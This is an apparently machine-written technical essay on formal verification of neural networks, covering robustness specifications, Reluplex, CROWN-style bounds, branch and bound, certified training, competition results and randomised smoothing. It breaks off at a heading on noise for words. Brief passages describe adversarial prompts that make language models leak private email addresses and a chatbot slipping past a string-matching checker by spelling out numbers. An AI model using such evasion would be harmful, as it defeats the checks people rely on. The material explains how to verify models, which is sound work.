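# Formal guarantees for neural network behaviour: what verification and stability arguments can and cannot certify for language models

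## What must a formal guarantee about a neural network state?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, instead of test runs, to show that a program meets its specification. In 1949 Alan Turing wrote a proof that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about neural networks back to Turing's method of proving a small fact about each instruction and then combining those facts.

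Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, fit this tradition awkwardly. Turing could check his routine against a definition of the factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, or of a correct translation from English to Hindi. People use learned networks for such tasks because they cannot write the definition down. Albarghouthi therefore considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic. People can still hope to prove a narrower statement about how a network behaves, and the value of the proof depends heavily on which statement they choose.

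### Networks, tokens and sampling

A neural network is a function: a list of numbers goes in and another list of numbers comes out. In between sit layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by constants, adds further constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The constants are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed. A very common choice for the nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. Albarghouthi's smallest example of a network has one input and two parameters, 2 and 1:

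f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

A classifier is a network with one output score for each possible label, and its prediction is the label with the highest score. A classifier for handwritten digits might take 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image, and return ten scores.

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that handles sequences. The input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed, finite vocabulary, usually pieces of words such as "ing" or "pre" (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). The output is the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To produce text, a sampler draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the sampler draws a special end token or the response reaches a length limit.

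The person running the model can make the draw bolder or more cautious with a setting called the temperature, τ. The network first gives each token i a score zᵢ, and then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through one step with the prompt "The dog chased" and a toy vocabulary of three words. The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 at temperature 1, 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 at temperature 2. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 for "cat" at temperature 0.5 and 0.46 at temperature 2, which do not match the formula.) As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of sampling the top-scoring token approaches 1.

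The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up that prompt's response distribution. The network is a function that always gives the same probabilities for the same input, and the randomness comes from sampling the tokens. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, point to this randomness as a noticeable difference from the image classifiers for which researchers built most verification methods, since a chatbot asked the same question twice may give different answers.

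### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof, or the checked output of a trustworthy procedure, that a stated model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For the tiny network above, the model is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), the inputs are all x between 0.9 and 1.1, and the property is that the output is at least 2.5. The proof is that 2x + 1 increases with x, so its smallest value on this range is 2.8, at x = 0.9, and the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.

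A small change to the input range or the parameters can make the claim false. If the range starts at 0.7, the claim is false because the output there is 2.4. If further training moves the first parameter from 2 to 1.5, the output at 0.9 drops to 2.35 and the claim is again false, even though the inputs and the property are unchanged.

The inputs and the property together form the specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the usual notation, a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ picks out the inputs and Ψ is the condition on the outputs. The verification problem for a network N is to decide whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ. A counterexample is an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ.

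By far the most studied specification is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the predicted label alone. Let x₀ be an image with true label y₀, let F(x) be the label the classifier predicts for x, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any single pixel. The specification reads:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, F(x) = y₀

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference in any one pixel. The perturbation set is all the images x that meet the condition. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, restates the problem as finding the smallest margin in this set for each wrong label y′, where the margin is the score of y₀ minus the score of y′. If the smallest margin is above zero for every wrong label, no permitted change can flip the prediction. The restatement is useful because a verifier rarely has to find the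 minimum exactly. Proving that every margin stays at or above 0.3, for example, is enough to guarantee the prediction. If the verifier can prove only that a margin stays at or above −0.2, the question remains open, because the true minimum could be 0.1 or −0.1.

A local robustness guarantee covers only inputs near one point, so a certificate for one photograph of a stop sign does not extend to another photograph. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also defines a global version, which covers a whole region of inputs, and reports that it appears significantly harder to check.

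The first part of the certificate needs more care for a language model, because the parameters alone do not determine what users will see. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) say that the guarantees from *BEAVER*, their verifier for language model responses, depend on the particular parameters, the prompts they studied, sampling at temperature 1, a cap on response length, and a tolerance below which the verifier does not examine unlikely responses. For the purposes of the certificate, the same parameters run at temperature 0.7 are a different model.

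### Sound without complete, complete without sound

Most people produce such proofs with a verifier, a program that takes a network and a specification and returns a verdict. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), the verdict is proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, and as complete if, for any network, it reaches a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

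A verifier can be sound, meaning that it never declares a false statement proved, without being complete, meaning that it can prove every true one. Albarghouthi describes a sound but incomplete way of handling the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks use in place of the ReLU and that is hard to reason about exactly. The verifier replaces the curve with a few boxes that contain it. For inputs between 0 and 1, it assumes only that the output lies between 0.5 and 0.73. Suppose the statement to be proved is that the output stays below 0.65 for all inputs between 0 and 0.5. This is true, since the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, but the box allows outputs up to 0.73, so the verifier returns "inconclusive". The method is still sound because the boxes leave out no real behaviour. Bound propagation, the field's main technique, is also sound but incomplete.

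Conversely, a verifier can be complete but not sound. Suppose a program draws 1,000 random images from a perturbation set, reports a counterexample if the label changes on any of them, and otherwise reports "proved". The program is complete because it settles every question, and it does so quickly. But it is not sound, because it can miss a counterexample. If one image in a million changes the label, it will wrongly report "proved" about 999 times in 1,000.

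That program is a caricature, but real verifiers also go wrong, through bugs in their code. *SoundnessBench* exists for this reason.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of verification problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a tool that returns "proved" for any of these problems must be wrong. Earlier benchmarks mostly relied on comparing different tools' verdicts.

Some verifiers for ReLU networks are both sound and complete, but their computing time grows very steeply with the size of the network. When the two properties conflict, soundness must take priority, because an incomplete verifier wastes some effort while an unsound one produces certificates that may be false.

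### Four claims about one chatbot

People use the word "guarantee" for claims that have little in common. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that must not give out the home addresses of its staff. A fixed program, the oracle, compares each response with a list of those addresses and returns pass or fail. Here are four things the hospital might hear from its supplier (the figures are invented):

- *A claim about every input in a set.* "Take this 20-word question about where Dr Osei lives, and replace any of its words by any of three listed synonyms. For every resulting prompt, if the sampler always picks the most probable token, the response contains no listed address."
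- *An exact bound on a probability.* "For the prompt 'Where does Dr Osei live?', at temperature 1 and with at most 32 tokens, the probability that the response contains a listed address is between 0.01 and 0.03."
- *A statistical bound.* "With 95% confidence, the chatbot reveals a listed address in fewer than 0.1% of conversations of the kind it had last month."
- *A theorem about training.* "Because the step size was below a stated constant, no step of gradient descent raised the chatbot's training loss."

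The synonym claim covers about a trillion prompts (four options for each of 20 words), and a single leak among them would refute it. It does not apply to a 21-word question.

The probability bound is also proved, with no confidence level attached, but it allows leaks. If 10,000 people ask the chatbot that question, the hospital should expect between 100 and 300 of them to receive an address. The bound is "exact" because its two limits, 0.01 and 0.03, are proved, although the chatbot's next response remains uncertain.

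To support the 95% claim, the supplier could have sampled 3,000 conversations at random and found no leaks. If the true leak rate were 0.1% or higher, a sample of that size would contain no leaks less than 5% of the time. This calculation is valid only for conversations drawn from the same source as the sample, which here is last month's patients. It does not cover people trying to extract an address, because they write differently from those patients.

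The training theorem contains no statement about addresses. In Krishnamurthy's account, the training loss adds up how improbable each actual next token in the training text was under the network's predictions. If that text contained a staff address, training could lower the loss by making the network better at reproducing the address.

A single study can combine several of these claims, and it helps to distinguish them. Wadhwa and colleagues compute a proven bound for each prompt, then treat 300 randomly drawn prompts as a sample from a larger distribution of adversarial ones. They find with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution lead the model to output a leaked private email address with probability above 10%. The 10% figure rests on the proven bounds for individual prompts, while the 42% is a statistical inference from the sample.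 The result certifies bad behaviour, which is also a legitimate use of a certificate.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) divides the field differently, into Boolean, approximate, anytime approximate and statistical guarantees. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives a similar list. These categories rank methods by how precisely they answer a question about a trained network. They are more useful for choosing a method than for telling a hospital what has been guaranteed about the system it bought.

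### Why tests are not certificates, and when they are worth more

A failed test disproves a universal claim by supplying a counterexample, but a passed test shows only that the network behaves correctly on one input. In the digit classifier example, suppose each pixel is stored as one of 256 brightness levels and can change by up to a tenth of the full range. Every pixel then has at least 26 permitted values, so the perturbation set around a single image contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images, of which testing can cover only a negligible fraction.

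An attack searches for the perturbation most likely to fool the classifier, which makes it a better test than trying images at random, but a failed search still doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verifiers as approaching the network's true robustness from opposite sides. An attack that finds nothing may overestimate robustness, and a sound verifier may underestimate it.

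Tests can become part of a certificate if someone fixes the sampling scheme and proves what the results imply. The procedure in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) does this by testing until there is enough evidence to establish a stated probabilistic property. The resulting guarantee is statistical, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that statistical methods may miss rare events. The same report calls testing and simulation crucial for safety-critical systems even though they carry no formal guarantee.

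It is easy to prove guarantees that hardly matter. A classifier that labels every image "7" never changes its label under any perturbation, so every picture of a 7 gets a robustness certificate. A hospital chatbot that must not reveal addresses would satisfy its specification if it answered every question with "I cannot help with that". It could also reveal an address and still pass by spelling out the house number in words, if the oracle that checks its output only looks for strings on a list. Wadhwa and colleagues say that their guarantees are relative to whatever the oracle checks, and their privacy oracle checks for 3,294 particular email addresses.

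More realistic specifications have gaps too. Albarghouthi discusses a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. Researchers set out to verify that when the other plane is more than 55,947 feet away and much slower, one of the network's output scores stays below 1,500. Writing that property required knowledge of collision avoidance, and it covers only slow, distant intruders. A pilot deciding whether to trust the system might learn more from a few hundred well-chosen simulated near misses than from a proof of this property. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think writing the specification is harder than verifying it.

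Huang and colleagues define verification as checking a system against its specification, and validation as checking whether it meets its users' needs. A certificate covers only verification. If a nurse testing the hospital's chatbot gets an address out of it by asking for directions to Dr Osei's house, the synonym certificate is still valid, but the hospital should switch the chatbot off.

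## How do verifiers prove that a classifier is robust, and how far do they scale?

To certify local robustness, a verifier has to show that a margin stays above zero over a whole perturbation set. Here is a margin small enough to check by hand. An image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1. The score of the true label minus the score of the only other label is

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4

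and the verifier must prove that f is positive for every such image. The statement is true. The smallest value of f is 0.4, which occurs, for instance, when both pixels are 0.

The first ReLU's input, x₁ + x₂, is never negative here, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. Researchers call a neuron like this stable. The second ReLU is unstable. Its input, x₁ − x₂, ranges from −1 to 1, so the ReLU passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Unstable neurons make verification hard. If every neuron in a network were stable, the margin would be a linear function of the pixels, and we could find its minimum by setting each pixel with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each pixel with a negative coefficient to its highest.

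### Exact search

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) turned the proof into a search for a counterexample. In the example, their program would look for pixel values between 0 and 1 that make f zero or negative. Every condition in that search is linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, either finds values that satisfy a set of linear conditions or shows that none exist.

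Reluplex extends the simplex method by giving each ReLU two variables, one for the number that goes in and one for the number that comes out. The search may temporarily break the rule that connects them. It could begin with both pixels at 0 and the output of the second ReLU at 0.4. All the linear conditions hold, because 0 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0, but the ReLU of 0 is 0 and not 0.4. Reluplex then tries to repair the violation by adjusting variables one at a time. If the repairs keep failing, it splits the problem on that neuron:

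- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU passes its input on, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.4 = 2x₂ + 0.4. This is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero, and f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.4. This is also at least 0.4.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

A program that tried every combination of cases for n ReLUs would have to check up to 2ⁿ. Reluplex avoids most of this work because many ReLUs never need to be split into cases. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The researchers proved several properties, including that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

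Mixed-integer programming does the same job with general-purpose optimisation software. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output a, the program adds a switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0 the constraints force the output to zero, and with δ = 1 they force it to equal the input. The solver then minimises the margin over the pixels and the switches together. Katz and colleagues saw the same explosion of cases with this encoding. It is now used mainly as a component for smaller networks, and newer methods are compared against it. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports substantial speedups over it on classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs.

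### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which evidence for a "yes" can be checked quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and anyone can check a proposed one by running the network on it. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in that a fast method for one kind would give a fast method for every kind in the class.

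The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions such as "A or B or not C". A ReLU can express such a condition. If A, B and C are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A verifier that could quickly settle every question about every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

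So we should not expect a verifier to be sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases as networks grow, and doesn't determine how long any particular network takes to verify. When researchers first checked the ten standard properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 of the resulting questions within 116 seconds each. The competition also included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them.

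The theorem also does not rule out sound verifiers that sometimes return "inconclusive", or training a network to be easy to verify. Both approaches have been more productive than searching for a faster exact method.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest sound method computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The highest possible value works the other way round. For the example:

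| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| f | 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6 | 2 − 0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |

A lower bound of −0.6 is inconclusive, although the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low by 1 because the interval method treats the two neurons as independent, even though they share both inputs. It therefore combines two outputs that cannot occur together. The first ReLU outputs 0 only when both pixels are 0, while the second outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

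In a deep network this error compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, where they replaced the bounds on some inner neurons of digit classifiers with interval bounds to spread a verification across two graphics processors. The lower bounds on the outputs moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six such layers. The bounds were still valid, but a lower bound hundreds of units too low is no use for proving that a margin is positive.

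### Replacing the ReLU by straight lines

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive,

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). As Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe it, the method then works backwards from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU by one of its lines until only a linear function of the input is left.

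In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is ½(z + 1). The calculation goes as follows.

1. Start from f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4.
2. Replace the first ReLU by x₁ + x₂, which is exact because that neuron is stable.
3. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on the ReLU. Replace it by ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1).
4. Collect terms: f ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1.
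5. Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are 0, where it equals −0.1.

The bound has risen from −0.6 to −0.1 because the verifier adds up each pixel's contributions before taking a minimum. It is still below zero, so the verifier would still return "inconclusive".

The slope λ of the lower line can be chosen, and α-CROWN, a later version, searches for the best value by gradient ascent. Consider ReLU(z) − z/2 for z between −1 and 1, whose true minimum is 0. The lower line gives a bound of −0.5 with λ = 0 or λ = 1, and a bound of 0 with λ = ½. In a large network, each unstable neuron has its own λ, and tuning them all together can tighten the final bound considerably. Tuning does not help with f, because the lower bound on f uses only the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

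### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines cannot make the proof succeed in this example. On a graph of the ReLU for inputs from −1 to 1, the smallest convex region containing the curve is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. At input 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.5. When both pixels are 0, the relaxed margin can therefore be as low as 0 − 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. Any method that replaces this neuron with a convex region over the neuron's own input must include the whole triangle, so it cannot prove a lower bound on the margin above −0.1. The mixed-integer program has the same limit if the solver lets the switch δ take fractional values.

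Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this matters in practice. They brought the existing methods of this kind into one framework and used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds it allows, on classifiers for digits and small photographs. These bounds closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. The barrier therefore rules out a large improvement from better single-neuron relaxations alone. An image may still be robust when a verifier fails to prove it, just as f is positive everywhere despite its relaxed bound of −0.1.

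Constraints that draw on more than the neuron's own input can get past the barrier. For pixels between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never larger than x₁. Using that inequality in place of the upper line gives

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ + 0.4 = x₂ + 0.4 ≥ 0.4

which is a proof, and an exact one. The triangle misses it because it contains only the difference between the pixels and not their separate values. Constraints of this sort are easy to spot in a two-pixel network and much harder to find among thousands of neurons. Leading verifiers do generate some automatically, under the name of cutting planes. Their main way past the barrier, though, is to go back to splitting.

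### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the case splits of Reluplex with the fast bounds of CROWN. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the set by whether the neuron's input is positive or negative, and bounds the margin on each part. It drops every part with a positive lower bound and splits the others again.

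For f, one split is enough. It gives the same two cases as the Reluplex search, and in each case the margin is linear with a minimum of 0.4. Splitting on a pixel also works. Halving the range of x₁ narrows the range of x₁ − x₂ to [−1, 0.5] in one half and [−0.5, 1] in the other. New upper lines for these ranges give lower bounds of about 0.07 and 0.23. Both are below the true minimum of 0.4, but they are positive, which is enough for the proof. Splitting on inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input aircraft networks. For images with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split on neurons instead because there are too many inputs to split.

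The argument is sound only if the parts cover the whole set. Splits at zero obviously do, but other schemes need a proof. *FocusBranch* (2026) deals with attackers who can change only a few pixels, and it splits the set by which pixels they change. It proves that the union of the sets produced by a split is exactly the original set, so the original is safe if each of them is safe.

Meanwhile, the verifier runs an attack. Most tools use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that lowers the margin while keeping it inside the perturbation set. The lowest margin the attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. The search ends when the lower bound rises above zero, the upper bound falls below zero, or time runs out. *E-Globe* replaces the attack with an optimisation problem that represents the ReLUs exactly, and its upper bounds are much tighter.

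α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, follows this scheme. The β in its name refers to a way of using the information in a split without solving a fresh optimisation problem for each part. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on x₂ − x₁ in the half where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The answer is 0, but a calculation over the whole square gives −1. Since x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative in this half, adding β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one. With β = 1 the terms cancel and the bound is 0. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this turns the work on each part into ordinary matrix multiplication, so that a graphics processor can bound thousands of parts at once and tune all the values of α and β by gradient steps.

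Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that all teams used CPUs in 2020, but by 2022 the top three all used GPUs and branch and bound. In the worst case, a verifier may still have to split the problem into 2ⁿ parts for a network with n unstable neurons. These verifiers are fast in practice because good bounds settle most of the parts early.

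### Training for the verifier

Training a network purely for accuracy does nothing to make it easier to verify. Certified training addresses this by changing the network rather than the verifier. Each training step computes bounds on the margins over the perturbation set around each training image, then penalises the network for the worst margin the bounds allow. This encourages the network to be robust in a way that even crude bounds can detect.

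In the two-pixel example, suppose training reduces the weight on the second ReLU from 1 to 0.3. The interval bound on f becomes 0 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the least computationally demanding method now proves the property without splitting. But the original network was already robust, and training removed most of its sensitivity to the difference between the pixels only because the interval method could not prove that robustness. That sensitivity may have been useful for telling images apart.

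Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained by a recent method of this type that combines interval bounds with training on attacked images. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 lets each pixel value change by just under 1% of its full range, and a radius of 8/255 by about 3%. The time limit for α,β-CROWN was 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images per network.

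| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

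Training the same CNN-7 architecture for the larger radius instead of the smaller one lowers its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 percentage points. Even at the smaller radius, the network misclassifies about one in six unperturbed images, whereas classifiers trained only for accuracy passed 95% on this dataset years ago, mostly with larger networks. At 8/255, the network misclassifies 43% of unperturbed images and is provably stable and correct on 35%, which is a large loss of accuracy for protection against changes that a person would barely notice.

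The cases in the unsettled column make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower one's, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, depending on how the unsettled cases would turn out. The range for the narrower network is 66.04% to 72.62%, so these numbers don't show which is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computation on those questions alone.

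### What the 2026 competition settled

VNN-COMP 2026 tested thirteen tools on a set of networks and specifications, using rented hardware of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it over two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code.

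Another entrant, SuperSimple, gives some idea of how many of these results require advanced methods. It runs one attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, partly because it ran without a graphics processor. Still, attacks take little compute, and branching helps mainly with proofs.

The 94% describes this particular collection of questions. Almost a third of them come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. The results vary a great deal between benchmarks, and the size of the network does not explain why:

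| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(The last three columns give the results of α,β-CROWN.)

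VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table, with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and two other tools 15 each. These results don't establish that verification now works in general for networks with over a hundred million parameters, because the properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, and only slightly, the change does not reach most neurons in the early layers and few of the rest become unstable, so almost all of the 138 million parameters multiply numbers that barely change. Eighteen proofs on one network are also weak evidence of how often the method would succeed on an image and radius chosen for a practical reason.

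The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, yet no tool proved any of their properties. Most of those properties are false and so can't be proved, but nine were still undecided at the end. Verifiers also struggled with the hard cases from certified training. The organisers selected 60 questions about the six networks described above, favouring those that α,β-CROWN had previously taken a long time to settle or failed to settle. The best tool settled 38, 27 of them by proof, even though these networks had been trained to be verifiable.

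The size of the perturbation set often matters more than the size of the network. One benchmark tests whether classifiers of indoor scenes photographed by a robot keep the same label when the camera moves slightly. The top three tools settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements include shifts of 0.01 millimetres and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than those a moving robot would have to tolerate.

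Memory is another limit, and the parameter count is again a poor guide to how much a verifier needs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran α,β-CROWN on a digit classifier whose parameters take up about 1.5 megabytes. During branch and bound, the tool needed about 1.5 gigabytes, mostly to store a separate set of slopes α for every part of the perturbation set it was working on. Splitting the parameters between two processors did not reduce memory use.

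## Can random perturbation certify models too large to analyse?

Bound propagation and branch and bound analyse the computations inside a network, so they need more computation as it gains layers and neurons. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of one input and derives a certificate from how often each answer appears. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. No other certification method could handle ImageNet at the time.

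### The vote and its radius

Take any classifier f and an image x. Add random noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, ask f for a label, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g gives the same label to every image closer to x than

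R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a bell-curve variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker staying within that radius could turn one value from black to white, or change 100 values by 0.116 each.

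The proof needs no knowledge of the network because it considers the worst function that fits the vote. Suppose there are two labels, and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too, but the old and new clouds overlap, and f has to give the same answers wherever they do. All we know about f is that it returns label A on 99% of the old cloud. The most damaging f puts its 1% of wrong answers at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ, where the shift increases their weight the most. For this f, the share of A in the new cloud is

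Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. A shift of length 1 gives Φ(2.33 − 2), about 0.63, so A still wins. At length 1.16 the share reaches one half. The real network cannot do worse than the worst function, whether it has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can follow from pA and pB alone, because the worst function really does change its label just beyond R.

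### What the certificate costs

The certificate covers only g, the vote. The original network f may still misclassify an image very close to x. An operator who certifies the vote but deploys f alone to save computing time has no certificate for the outputs users see.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius is about 2.5σ. Increasing it by about half, to about 3.8σ, takes 100,000 copies that all get the same label.

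Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the procedure declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can push the vote close to even. The right label is still the true winner, so the certificate remains valid, but a small sample can't establish the winner and the procedure declines to answer.

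Accuracy also falls, even after training on noisy images, because the network has to recognise images under heavy noise. At radius 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and a standard accuracy of 67%. At radius 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

The radius R also allows only a small change per value when an attacker changes every pixel. If all d values change by the same amount, each can move by only R/√d. For a digit image with 784 values, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of 0.04 per value, or about 11 of 255 brightness steps. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, it allows 0.003, which is less than one step. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If a photograph is four times as wide and four times as high, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large and R grows as fast as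 √d. This works only if the extra pixels repeat what their neighbours already show, and it only stops the allowed change per pixel from shrinking.

### Noise for words

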